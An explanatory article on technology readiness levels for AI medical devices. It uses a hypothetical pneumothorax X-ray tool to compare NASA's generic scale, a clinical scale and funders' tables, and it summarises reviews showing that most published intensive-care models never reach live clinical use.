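# Technology readiness levels for AI medical devices, and which claims of trustworthiness each level supports

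## Readiness levels, AI medical devices and claims of trustworthiness

A technology readiness level (TRL) describes a technology's maturity on a scale from 1, a first idea, to 9, a system proven in routine use. NASA devised the scale to judge new technology for spacecraft. Defence departments and research funders later adopted it, and some researchers now apply it to medical artificial intelligence (AI). An AI medical device is software, or a device containing such software, that uses a trained model for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A trustworthiness claim is a statement that the device has a property that would justify relying on it, such as accuracy, safety, fairness or robustness.

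### The nine levels

Technology readiness levels grew out of NASA's flight readiness review, in which engineers check before a launch that the vehicle is fit to fly. In 1969, while the agency was planning space stations to follow the Apollo programme, someone suggested a similar review for technology that did not exist yet, to find out whether anyone could build the vehicle at all. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces the scale from that suggestion to its present use. By NASA's account, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-step version in 1974. He and two colleagues published it in 1989, concerned that later missions too often failed to use the technology that NASA's research projects produced. The handovers that worked were those in which the research team had brought the technology close to flight readiness.

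John Mankins, also at NASA, added two more steps. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, presents the scale as a way to assess one technology and to compare the maturity of different kinds. In generic terms the levels are these:

1. Researchers observe and report the basic principles.
2. They formulate a concept for applying those principles.
3. Experiments give a proof of concept.
4. The basic parts work together in a laboratory.
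5. The parts work together in a relevant environment, meaning a simulated or fairly realistic one.
6. A prototype works in a relevant environment.
7. A prototype works in the operational environment (for NASA, space).
8. The complete system passes its qualification tests.
9. The complete system proves itself in actual operation.

From level 4 upwards, the object under test increasingly resembles the finished product, and the place of testing increasingly resembles the place of use. Mankins's example for level 5 is a new solar-cell material, built into a real array and tested in a vacuum chamber under an artificial sun. His example for level 6 is a new kind of radiator that engineers would have to test on a spacecraft, because they cannot reproduce weightlessness, vacuum and the heat conditions of space together on the ground. Choudhury (2022), in *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework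 for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the levels for a health readership into laboratory research (1 to 4), development with a working prototype (5 to 7) and operation (8 and 9).

The scale is meant for people who must decide whether to fund a technology, build on it or buy it. Its use in defence is the clearest example. In 1999 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, applied the levels to technology in both successful and troubled weapons programmes. It found that the Department of Defense had included technology at levels ranging from 2 to 9, and that the immature items caused most of the extra cost and delay. It advised the department to acquire nothing below level 7. The European Space Agency adopted the scale in the mid-2000s, and in 2011 an expert group dominated by large industries recommended it for all European Union research funding.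 Parts of the Horizon 2020 programme used it from 2014, though the health chapter of the first work programme did not. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) still define the nine levels for any call for proposals that requires one.

Héder argues that the scale lost detail as it spread to new users. The 1989 version set a separate threshold for each kind of component. Electronics could fly after ground tests at level 5, while propulsion needed level 6 and preferably 7. Later users mostly kept the numbers but dropped the thresholds. He also points out that space hardly changes, whereas software's environment changes constantly. SHA-1, a cryptographic function that was safe when it appeared in the 1990s, could be broken by 2015 with about $100,000 of rented computing. In his view, "level 8" therefore means very little for information technology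 unless the speaker adds an environment and a date. This is sound advice for hospitals too, because their scanners and patients change. In 2017 he wrote that nobody had adapted the scale to healthcare. Fleuren, Thoral and colleagues began to fill that gap in 2020 with a clinical version in *Machine learning in intensive care medicine*.

### When software becomes a medical device

A hypothetical program checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and flags the suspicious ones. Whether it counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. Under US law, AI is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). A program that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably fall outside that definition, but it could become a device if it started to produce diagnostic output.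 Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images (Covington, *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software*, 2026). The X-ray program is therefore a device in the United States. It is also a device in the European Union, where *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) covers software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis.

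A device's intended use is the maker's statement of what the device is for, which patients it is for, who will use it and in what setting. (British regulators say "intended purpose" and treat the two terms as interchangeable.) For the X-ray tool, it might be "software that flags suspected pneumothorax on chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments, so that a radiologist reads those images first". Each phrase adds something the maker has to prove. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), says in *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software as a medical device* (2023) that if a maker doesn't specify the patients, regulators will assume the largest population possible. The maker then needs evidence for all of it. In one of the guidance's examples, developers of an eye-screening product for "patients with diabetes" had trained the model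 only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The guidance tells the maker to name that narrower group and to exclude people with type 1.

A disclaimer does not necessarily stop a product from counting as a medical device if the product does more than the disclaimer says. Advertising counts towards the intended use, along with the label and instructions. Participants at a February 2026 workshop on products built on large language models went further. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their view that disclaimers are insufficient and that a product's actual function and risk should determine whether it is a device. This is the participants' opinion, not MHRA policy.

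Authorisation, or permission to sell a device, comes from different bodies in different places. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. In the European Union, independent certifiers called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk products, and the maker then applies the CE mark. In the United Kingdom, the MHRA oversees the market. Approved bodies are the equivalent of notified bodies for Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

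### How to measure a chest X-ray tool

Accounts of how well such a tool performs use three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a pneumothorax that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of X-rays without one that the tool does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all the X-rays that show a pneumothorax, which depends on the patients and not on the tool.

A clinician looking at an alert wants to know something else again: how likely is it that this alert is right? Statisticians call that the positive predictive value, and it depends on all three numbers:

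positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. An emergency department takes 10,000 chest X-rays, and 200 of them (2%) show a pneumothorax. The tool flags 180 of these and misses 20. It also flags 490 (5%) of the 9,800 clear images, so only 27% of its 670 alerts are correct. On a chest surgery ward where the prevalence is 20%, the same tool produces 1,800 true alerts and 400 false ones from 10,000 X-rays, so 82% are correct. The claim that "82% of alerts are correct" is therefore almost useless to the emergency department unless the maker says which setting the figure applies to.

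Whether a performance figure is good also depends on the device's job. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes a product that sorts chest X-rays into normal and possibly abnormal, reports the normal ones by itself and sends the rest to a physician. On roughly 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, so it sent nearly two-thirds of the normal images to a physician. That is defensible for a system that removes the radiologist from the cases it clears, because the dangerous error is a missed abnormality and it makes very few of those. The same specificity would be close to useless in a tool meant to bring urgent cases to the front of the queue, because the tool would mark most of the queue as urgent.

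The source of the test images matters as much as the score. In internal validation, developers train the tool on X-rays from one hospital and test it on images held back from the same collection. In external validation, they test it on X-rays from a different source, such as a hospital with other scanners and other patients. Studies also differ in when the data are collected. A retrospective study uses archived images, usually taken because a clinician needed them for another purpose. In a prospective study, the investigators write the plan first and then collect data from patients as they arrive. These distinctions are independent, so developers can run an external test entirely on archived images, or a prospective test at the same hospital that supplied the training data.

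The MHRA warns that retrospective data alone often cannot fully support an intended purpose, because the data were not collected to test it. It gives the example of a fictional product that helps general practitioners find gall bladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. The maker's data came from a single centre of excellence, where specialists used one type of scanner. More than 80% of the patients were women, and the youngest was 43. No general practitioner had tried the software. In the example, the maker has to run a new study with general practitioners and restrict the product to patients aged 45 to 75, and authorisation comes two years late. The software may have been good, but the evidence concerned different users and equipment, and partly different patients, from those the product was intended for.

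### Trust and what would justify it

A good sales demonstration can make a radiologist more willing to rely on a tool without changing its sensitivity. Writers on medical AI have often blurred this difference between a user's attitude and a property of the tool. Starke and colleagues set out to clarify the vocabulary with a panel of 18 experts from computer science, medicine, philosophy, ethics and the social sciences, who began with a three-day workshop in Lausanne in 2022 and then worked through five cases in writing.

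The panel agreed on a fairly minimal definition of trust as giving an AI system discretion over a specific healthcare task. People do this in the hope of some benefit and under uncertainty, and they make themselves vulnerable by doing it. Trustworthiness consists of the functions and qualities of the system that would justify this reliance, morally as well as practically. Trust is warranted when it rests on those qualities, so that the evidence supports it. Someone who trusts a sound tool only because its brochure is attractive would not meet the panel's definition of warranted trust, which requires the tool's trustworthiness to cause the trust. A clinician who ignores a well-tested X-ray alert out of general suspicion of computers shows what Starke and colleagues call unwarranted distrust, which could harm a patient.

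One of the five cases shows the harm misplaced trust can do. Hospitals across the United States used Optum's software in managing the care of more than 200 million people, directing extra care to the patients with the greatest predicted need. A 2019 study found that the software systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. The model did not use race as an input, but this did not prevent the bias. Health systems had accepted the product and were acting on its scores throughout this time.

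The panel therefore concluded that institutions should focus on using these tools in a trustworthy way and stop treating more trust as the goal, since marketing can raise trust without improving the system. This reasoning holds even though the panel was narrow. Sixteen of its 18 members were based in Europe, and none were patients or nurses. The organisers had also recruited people who already thought "trust" a useful word for AI, while some philosophers think it is the wrong word.

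Others accept the word but dispute where trustworthiness lies. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of 14 academics and concludes that trustworthiness is a relational process, not merely a feature of a tool, and that it involves the people who build and run the system and the institutions around them. This is partly right, since the pneumothorax tool is of no use to a patient if the radiologist on duty never looks at the flagged list. But it is a reason to describe trustworthiness more fully. A claim about the tool as used by emergency radiologists in a specified kind of hospital already covers many of those relationships, and investigators can still check it, which would be much harder for a claim that the tool is trustworthy because the relationships are good.

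### The trouble with "trustworthy"

Much of the official language about trustworthy AI gives no way to check whether a system qualifies. *Trustworthy AI* became a slogan of European policy through the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission. Goisauf and colleagues count 29 mentions of trust or trustworthiness in the EU's AI Act and find that law and policy scarcely define either term. *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* (2024) argues more precisely that the term lacks an operational definition, one that specifies which measurements or procedures would establish that a system is trustworthy. For instance, most guidelines agree that medical AI should be fair, but there are more than 20 fairness metrics, some of which conflict, and the guidelines seldom specify which to use or which groups of patients to compare.

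The paper describes two dangers in this vagueness. People may innocently misuse the word by treating trust as good in itself. In one review of ethics guidelines, only one document warned against trusting AI too much. Companies may also deliberately abuse the word for "ethics washing", which means displaying ethical values to the public while changing nothing of substance. This is easiest when nobody can say what would count as failing. The paper quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of four ethicists in the Commission's group of 52, who called the resulting guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague" and attributed the vagueness to industry's interests.

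Metzinger's account is first-hand, but it comes from one dissatisfied member of a large committee. The paper's broader thesis, that the missing definition is a major reason why so little medical AI reaches patients, is untested. The cost of large confirmatory studies, which the paper also mentions, could explain much of the shortfall. The paper also concedes that people can use the European guidelines for rigorous assessment, and cites methods that do. The narrower criticism still holds, because a buyer cannot check a maker's claim that a product is "trustworthy" unless the maker says what would prove it false.

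The MHRA's rule of thumb for intended purposes is to ask whether the claimed performance is testable. If no trial or body of clinical evidence could demonstrate it, the statement is probably inappropriate. The same rule can be applied to claims of trustworthiness. For the X-ray tool, it replaces the broad claim that the tool is trustworthy with narrower ones. An external validation can support or refute "Flags at least 90% of pneumothoraces on adult emergency X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data". "Treats men and women equally well" needs a definition of "equally well" and a test that includes enough men and women. "Patients do better when the hospital uses it" requires a study of patients, because archived images cannot show this. The tests, studies and records that a maker offers for such claims are its assurance evidence, which accumulates as the device matures. A team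 with a promising prototype has only some of this evidence, so the next question is what can be claimed for a system at each readiness level.

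## The scale in clinical terms, and where published systems stand on it

NASA's wording is hard to apply in a hospital. Level 5 of the generic scale requires a test in a "relevant environment", which for software that reads X-rays could mean an archive of old images, a live feed from the scanner or a reporting room with a radiologist in it. To avoid this ambiguity, Fleuren and colleagues rewrote each level as a kind of study. Three intensive-care doctors who do research in medical data science revised drafts with an academic specialist in machine learning until all four agreed. The result appeared in July 2020 as a three-page letter in *Intensive Care Medicine*.

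The definitions were written for intensive care, but almost nothing in them is specific to it, and later reviewers have applied them to triage tools and to software that writes clinical notes. From here on, "level" means a level on this clinical scale unless another scale is named.

### The nine clinical levels

The pneumothorax tool would pass through the levels as follows.

1. Problem identified. The team has read the literature and settled on a clinical question, such as whether software could find collapsed lungs sooner than a radiologist who reads images in order of arrival. It has no model and may have no data.
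2. Solution proposed. The team has described its methods in detail, found a set of X-rays and defined the outcome that the model should predict. It may also have registered the plan. Nobody has trained anything.
3. Prototype. A first model shows that the X-rays contain a signal that software can pick up. The idea is feasible, but a prototype that separates obvious cases from clear lungs may still miss the small ones.
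4. Model development. The team has refined the model and measured its performance on a task fixed beforehand, using its own hospital's images or a public collection. This is internal validation, so nobody knows how the model does on another hospital's X-rays.
5. Validation. The team has tested the model on realistic data from outside the population it used for training and testing, often archived images from other centres. Newly collected images also count, provided the model doesn't process them in real time. No hospital has connected the tool to its own systems.
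6. Real-time testing. The tool receives live X-rays through the hospital's systems, but the staff do not see its output. This is silent running, also called shadow deployment or a silent trial. Investigators can check that the data pipeline holds up and compare the tool's alerts with what radiologists found on their own. They can't find out what a radiologist would do with an alert.
7. Workflow integration. Radiologists see the alerts, and investigators assess safety, ease of use and the first effects on patients. Fleuren and colleagues label this a "phase 2" study, by analogy with drug trials. It can expose problems, but it will rarely prove that patients do better.
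8. Clinical outcomes tested. A randomised trial, or a comparison of the periods before and after the tool's introduction, measures what happens to patients with the tool and without it. For the X-ray tool, the outcome might be the time until a patient gets a chest drain. The team does not yet know whether any benefit lasts once the study is over.
9. Integration in practice. The final version is part of ordinary care, in several centres if appropriate, and somebody keeps checking it. The evidence consists of long-term evaluations, surveillance after introduction, reports of how clinicians have adapted, and guidelines that recommend the tool.

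Levels 1 to 4 count as low readiness, 5 to 7 as middle, and 8 and 9 as high. After scoring a first batch of 20 papers, Fleuren and colleagues merged levels 3 and 4, and most later surveys report a single combined number for the two.

The clinical scale follows NASA's closely up to level 4. The main difference is at level 8, which a system reaches on the generic scale by being complete and passing its qualification tests, but on the clinical scale through a study of patient outcomes. The clinical definitions do not include authorisation, so software not yet authorised for sale could reach level 8 through a hospital's randomised trial, while a product on sale in thirty countries could be at level 5.

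Two systems at the same level may also have had very different amounts of testing. Fleuren and colleagues accept that no single study design suits every model and that some models warrant more testing than others, but they do not say which. A tool that moves images up a queue presumably needs less testing than one that sets the dose of a sedative.

### Funders' tables and automated ratings

Organisations that fund or support medical inventions often have their own readiness tables, some of which combine authorisation with clinical evidence. Life Sciences Hub Wales' *Understanding Sector-Based Technology Readiness Levels* has separate columns for medicines, medical devices and digital products. The X-ray tool is legally a device, but the digital column suits it better. In the device column, level 5 means animal or bench tests, and level 6 means trying a near-final prototype on a few healthy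 volunteers. Healthy volunteers do not have collapsed lungs, so testing the X-ray tool on them could measure its specificity but not its sensitivity.

In the Welsh digital column, level 6 is a small pilot with users in a real setting. Level 7 is a test at scale in a clinical setting, with an evaluation of outcomes and cost-effectiveness. Level 8 requires regulatory compliance, evaluation at scale in multiple settings, and a full business case. Level 9 is routine use with continued monitoring. The Hub describes the table as a flexible guide, and its digital column also covers changes to care pathways, which may involve no software.

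The University of Oxford's *Examples of activities on the Technology Readiness Level (TRL)* is stricter. Level 6 requires a team to have established usability with the intended users in their workplace. Level 7 requires a completed small or single-site evaluation of whether the tool improves clinical outcomes, and level 8 requires both a completed multi-site evaluation and market authorisation such as a CE mark. The table has no level 9. It is weak on software because digital health shares a column with diagnostic tests, so levels 3 to 5 mostly concern biomarkers, assays and manufacturing, and offer little guidance to a developer of an X-ray model.

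Researchers have begun to automate the assessment of readiness levels. *Streamlining medical software development with CARE lifecycle and CARE agent* (Hart, Day and Garcia, 2025) presents the CARE lifecycle, a framework for developing medical software that is meant to support clinical safety as well as technical maturity, and the CARE agent, an AI tool that assesses a project's readiness level. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) built a classifier for AI of any kind, which assigns a level from a plain-language description of the work. They merged three earlier frameworks, including a scale for machine learning in general, into nine levels that depend mainly on the environment the evidence comes from. They also cap the rating according to the state of the specification, the data, the experts' knowledge and the algorithm. They criticize existing scales because, among other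 things, an assessor may need internal documents to apply them.

Automation could help a funder with hundreds of applications by applying the same rules to each one. But a program that works only from a description cannot check whether the description is accurate. If the maker of the X-ray tool writes "validated in three hospitals" but means that the tool was tested on archived images from three hospitals, software or a careless reader could mistake this for level 7.

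### One X-ray tool at level 8 and level 5

Suppose the maker has tested the final version of the pneumothorax software on archived X-rays from three hospitals that supplied no training data. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. A regulator authorises the product on this evidence alone. The software has never run on a live feed or sent an alert to a radiologist on duty.

The maker can call this tool level 8 on the generic scale. In the version of that scale printed in *Artificial Intelligence in NICU and PICU* (Choudhury and Urena, 2022), level 8 means "completed and certified for commercial use", which describes the tool exactly. On the clinical scale, the tool is at level 5 because it has worked on images from other hospitals but has not been used on live cases.

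The tool's 8 rests on its authorisation, which is the nearest thing medicine has to a qualification test. Several versions of the scale in use treat authorisation as sufficient for level 8, and one places it higher. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review of AI for implants that stimulate the brain, puts routine use in an institution at level 8 and either adoption in several centres or regulatory clearance at level 9. A strict engineer could still fairly object to the 8, even in NASA's terms, because the generic levels build on one another and this tool skipped level 7, which requires a prototype working in the operational environment.

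| Scale | What level 8 requires | Level of the authorised X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Generic (NASA) | A complete system that has passed its qualification tests | 8 |
| Fleuren and colleagues | A study comparing patients' outcomes with and without the tool | 5 |
| Life Sciences Hub Wales, digital column | Authorisation, and evaluation at scale in multiple settings | 5 at most |
| University of Oxford, digital column | Authorisation, and a multi-site study of outcomes | 5 at most |
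| *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* | Routine use in an institution | 9, on a literal reading |

The generic level 8 and the clinical level 5 are both correct, but they support different claims. Level 8 supports the claims that the software is finished, that this version passed the tests the regulator accepted, and that a hospital may buy it for its intended use. Level 5 supports the claim that the model found about 90% of the pneumothoraces in archived X-rays from three hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Neither level supports the claim that patients get their chest drains sooner, because nobody has measured how long patients waited.

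When someone quotes a level without naming the scale, readers may overestimate or underestimate the evidence behind it. A hospital that is used to the clinical scale and reads "TRL 8" in a brochure will assume that a study has compared patients' outcomes. Managers who are used to NASA's scale and hear "level 5" from their own reviewers may picture a bench prototype and turn down a lawful product that has passed a reasonable test. Anyone quoting a level should name the scale as well as the environment and date that Héder asked for, as in "level 5 on the clinical scale, on archived X-rays taken at three hospitals between 2022 and 2025".

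### Intensive care has many models and few in use

The best evidence on where published systems stand comes from intensive care, where reviewers have applied the clinical scale three times. Fleuren and colleagues (2020) tested it on 172 papers from an earlier review of machine learning. They placed 160 (93%) at level 4 or below, eight at level 5, two at level 6 and two at level 8. *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021) reported a wider search, which found 494 studies of adult patients published up to July 2020. The results were similar, with 441 studies (89%) at level 4 or below, 35 at level 5, eight at level 6 and ten at level 8.

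*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) continued that search to June 2024. In just under four years, researchers had published another 1,263 eligible studies, more than two and a half times as many as in the previous 29 years. The paper placed 936 (74%) at level 4 or below and 302 (24%) at level 5. The remaining 25 (2%) were at level 6 (five studies), level 7 (five) and level 8 (15). None of the three surveys found a study at level 9.

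Level 5 has seen real progress, with the share of studies that included an external validation rising from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024. Above level 5 there has been very little movement. Berkhout and colleagues report a rise from 1% of studies in 2020 to 3% in 2024, but their figure for the whole period, 2.0%, is lower than the 3.6% in the older literature. Van de Sande and colleagues had described the field as moving horizontally, because researchers kept producing retrospective models instead of taking existing ones on to clinical evaluation, and four more years of papers fit that description well.

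How far a model gets seems to depend on its purpose. About a third of the studies at level 5 or below tried to predict which patients would die, and no study above level 5 did. Tools that analyse images or video did much better, with 13 of the 62 that Berkhout and colleagues found (about one in five) getting past level 5. This is encouraging for tools like the pneumothorax one, although the numbers are small and the review does not establish a cause. One plausible reason is that doctors can act on a flagged image but can't work out what to do from a predicted risk of death.

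No generative AI system in the review had passed level 5. All 30 generative studies used large language models. Sixteen were at levels 3 and 4, and 14 had some external validation. The review also included 40 studies of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy (for treatment, say) by trial and error. None of those systems was in a clinical workflow either.

### Weak studies at every level

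A high level does not guarantee a good study. Berkhout and colleagues assessed 1,103 studies with PROBAST, a standard tool for finding bias in research on prediction models, and judged 581 of them (53%) to be at high risk, mainly because of the statistical analysis. The earlier review found 81% at high risk, but most of the fall since then does not reflect better studies. The share at low risk hardly changed (12% before July 2020 and 11% after), while the share that reviewers could not judge, because the papers left the methods unclear, rose from 7% to 37%. Reviewers could not judge 25% of the papers that cited a reporting standard, compared with 43% of those that did not, but only 16% of all the studies cited one.

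External validation studies (level 5) are only somewhat less prone to bias than studies at lower levels. Between 2021 and 2024, 17% of them had a low risk of bias, compared with 9% of studies at lower levels. About five out of six external validations therefore had at least one serious or unexplained weakness in their methods.

The ten clinical studies that van de Sande and colleagues put at level 8 are also mixed. Five were randomised trials, and seven of the ten reported significantly better outcomes. In the largest randomised trial, with 380 patients, a model indicated when a patient could come off the ventilator, and the average time on it fell from about 44 days to 38. A sepsis warning system called InSight, which the review singles out because it had gone from prototype to clinical evaluation, shortened hospital stays and reduced deaths in a trial of 142 patients. Another study had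 only three patients. Two more found that software made doctors' lists of their patients' problems more complete, but did not show that patients did better as a result.

All these percentages are shares of studies, not the odds that a given model will succeed. Berkhout and colleagues did not follow individual models from one level to the next, so a model that went from prototype to trial over six years could appear in three papers at three levels. Nearly half of the studies that developed a model (562 of 1,215) used MIMIC, a single family of public databases, and some of the people who downloaded those records probably did not intend to build a product.

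### Other fields and later reviews

Outside intensive care the surveys are smaller, and most have similar results. In *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems*, Siira, Johansson and Nygren (2025) reviewed 86 studies, published up to September 2022, of AI that takes a patient's medical history or sorts patients by urgency. They placed 76 at level 5 or below, including a level 4 system for sorting adult chest X-rays. They gave no level to four studies that reviewed several systems. Of the other six, one was at level 6, two at level 7, one at level 8 and two at level 9.

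Those two studies at level 9 have no counterpart in intensive care. One explored how emergency nurses came to understand an AI triage system and use it in their work. The nurses worried at first that the system lacked the cultural understanding the job requires, but later found that it helped them give safe care. The other described who used a symptom-checking chatbot in a large health system and how urgent their cases were. The rating is defensible because both systems were in routine use. But as Siira and colleagues describe them, neither study tested whether patients did better, so a system can evidently reach level 9 without the outcome evidence that defines level 8.

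Berkhout and colleagues stopped searching in June 2024, so later reviews matter, although none covers intensive care as a whole. For *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz (2026) searched in December 2024 and selected 46 studies of models that predict deaths around birth. All 46 were at levels 3 to 5, most at level 3. This is probably partly because they did not search PubMed, the main index of medical research. They left it out because they were interested in computational work, and they concede that this may have favoured engineering papers over clinically validated ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI in lung cancer metastasis imaging* (2026) also put most of its 64 studies at level 5 or below.

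Note-taking software has got a little further. *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed systems that record a consultation and use a language model to draft the clinical note. It used the clinical scale, although such software may not count as a medical device. Its search, in February 2025, found 16 studies. Three were at level 7, meaning that clinicians were using the software with real patients, and one was at level 6. So language models had entered clinical work, even though Berkhout and colleagues had found none in intensive care. But the evidence was thin. The three studies at level 7 relied on surveys and interviews with clinicians, and none of the 16 considered the patients' perspective.

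| Survey | Field | Studies scored | Level 4 or below | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleuren and colleagues | Intensive care | 172 | 160 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| van de Sande and colleagues | Adult intensive care | 494 | 441 | 35 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Berkhout and colleagues | Adult intensive care | 1,263 | 936 | 302 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Siira and colleagues | History-taking and triage | 82 | 58 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
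| Kerimoğlu and colleagues | Note-taking | 16 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Radiology may be further ahead than any of these. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a narrative review from 2026, divides the work of a radiology department into nine stages and finds the strongest evidence for prioritising urgent images, interpreting images and writing reports. That evidence includes prospective studies of deployed systems and evaluations in several centres. The pneumothorax tool belongs to the prioritisation stage. The review's assessment is qualitative and does not assign levels on the clinical scale, so its finding of "early deployment readiness" can't go in the table.

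### Why raters disagree

Two publications rated the readiness of AI for critically ill newborns and children very differently. Choudhury and Urena applied the generic scale and concluded that most published articles were at level 7, close to implementation. Two years later, the systematic review *From bytes to bedside* (2024) found that most of the 262 studies it included were still at the stage of prototyping and model development. None reported a model in routine practice. The reviewers rated 77% of the studies at high risk of bias, usually because they had too few patients.

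The difference between the scales explains part of this, but the 2022 rating is also weakly supported, so the systematic review is the better guide. Choudhury and Urena did not count studies by level or explain how they scored them. They list eight examples, which they say are not exhaustive, and in seven of these nobody had compared the model with clinicians. They also write that the experiments in this literature were either retrospective or done in controlled settings with experts. If so, hardly any of the systems had worked in an operational environment, which level 7 of the generic scale requires.

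Reviewers also alter the scale before they apply it. The review of brain implants puts silent running at level 5, while the clinical scale puts it at level 6. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a 2026 review of software that grades surgeons' technique, combines levels 8 and 9 into a top category that includes both "regulatory-ready" systems and those in routine use. A system might therefore reach the top category when its team has only prepared the paperwork. Each change makes sense within its own review, but the levels are not comparable across reviews.

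The scale's published definitions leave some cases to judgement. Two reviewers in the note-taking survey scored every study independently and settled their differences by discussion. They put one study at level 6, although clinicians had used the software in a live test and afterwards said they felt more present with their patients. Under Fleuren and colleagues' definitions, level 6 ends when staff see the output, so level 7 seems to fit better. The reviewers may have thought that a single live test wasn't enough to count as "workflow integration", which is also reasonable.

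*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review with its own five-level scale, warns that choosing between neighbouring levels takes judgement and that its counts show only broad patterns. The review of brain implants gives a study the lower of two neighbouring levels when the paper has too little information to choose between them, a rule that would help in other reviews too. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI that recognises anatomy during gall bladder surgery, notes that its stages mark the highest step a study has demonstrated and do not indicate accuracy, product approval or the quality of the methods.

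Disagreements of this kind matter most in the middle of the scale, because raters are unlikely to mistake a prototype on a public dataset for a randomised trial. The surveys' main finding, that most published systems have never processed a live patient's data, would still hold if the raters had made many errors.

### Products that the surveys miss

All of these surveys cover published papers, and many commercial products never appear in one. Fleuren and colleagues recognised this limitation but thought it mild, because they expected adequately designed and tested models to be published in journals. That may be true of university projects, but it is a much less safe assumption for companies, which can sell an authorised device without publishing a study of how it performs in hospitals. The review of radiology workflow notes that data on commercial deployments are often not public, which makes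 an exhaustive assessment impractical.

The reviews' search methods can also miss products already in use. Siira and colleagues searched only for peer-reviewed papers, leaving out grey literature such as company and government reports. Berkhout and colleagues excluded any model whose use extended beyond intensive care, which would rule out a chest X-ray tool used throughout a hospital. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. So hospitals could be using AI products every day, including in intensive care, even though no intensive-care study reached level 9.

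The missing products are not necessarily at high readiness. Level 9 requires more than routine use, and a product that many hospitals have bought may have no public evidence beyond a test on archived images. Readers cannot determine such a product's level from the surveys. A hospital that wants to know the pneumothorax tool's level has to ask the maker for the studies and work it out from those.

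## Why one readiness level does not measure trustworthiness

A hospital that has obtained the maker's studies can place the pneumothorax tool at level 5 on the clinical scale. Level 5 means that the evidence comes from archived X-rays taken at other hospitals. It doesn't show whether the maker has changed the model since, how the tool performs on children, or whether anyone has looked for bias. Engineers and policy researchers have raised similar objections to readiness levels for AI in general, and many have built another scale in response. Few of these scales come from medicine, but most are easy enough to try on an X-ray tool.

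### Development also goes backwards

NASA's levels describe progress in one direction, but machine learning projects often return to earlier levels, because a new scanner produces images unlike those the model learned from, or because a pilot exposes a problem that only more research will solve. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed a scale that allows for this, the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. They consider NASA's process overkill for most software, but they also think industry too often pushes a model straight into a product and skips the work of fitting it into a larger system.

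The scale has ten levels. MLTRL 0 is theory, and MLTRL 1 is small experiments on sample data. At MLTRL 2 the team tests the principle on simulated or public data. At MLTRL 3 it turns its research code into a sound prototype, and at MLTRL 4 it tries that prototype on real data from the intended application. At MLTRL 5 the model becomes one module of a larger product, and responsibility begins to pass from researchers to product engineers. Many projects stall at this handover. At MLTRL 6 the engineers bring the code up to product standard, and at MLTRL 7 they connect it to existing systems. At MLTRL 8 they test the final version under expected conditions, and these tests include silent running. MLTRL 9 is deployment with continuous monitoring.

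A team moves up a level only by passing a review, and the panel is broader at higher levels. At MLTRL 0, the only reviewer is the head of the laboratory. Engineers join the panel at MLTRL 3. The review at MLTRL 6 must cover regulatory compliance. At MLTRL 8, the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product, which for a hospital tool would presumably include radiologists. After release, the product's owners repeat the review at regular intervals and can send the product back to an earlier level.

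Lavin and colleagues call a planned return to an earlier level a "switchback". A team at MLTRL 2 may choose to develop one part of its work and take another back to research. But any change to a component of the deployed version requires a switchback to MLTRL 7 or lower. If the maker of the X-ray tool retrains its model to cope with a new portable scanner, the new version has to repeat the integration tests and the silent running, whatever the regulator's separate rules for updates require, even though the product name stays the same.

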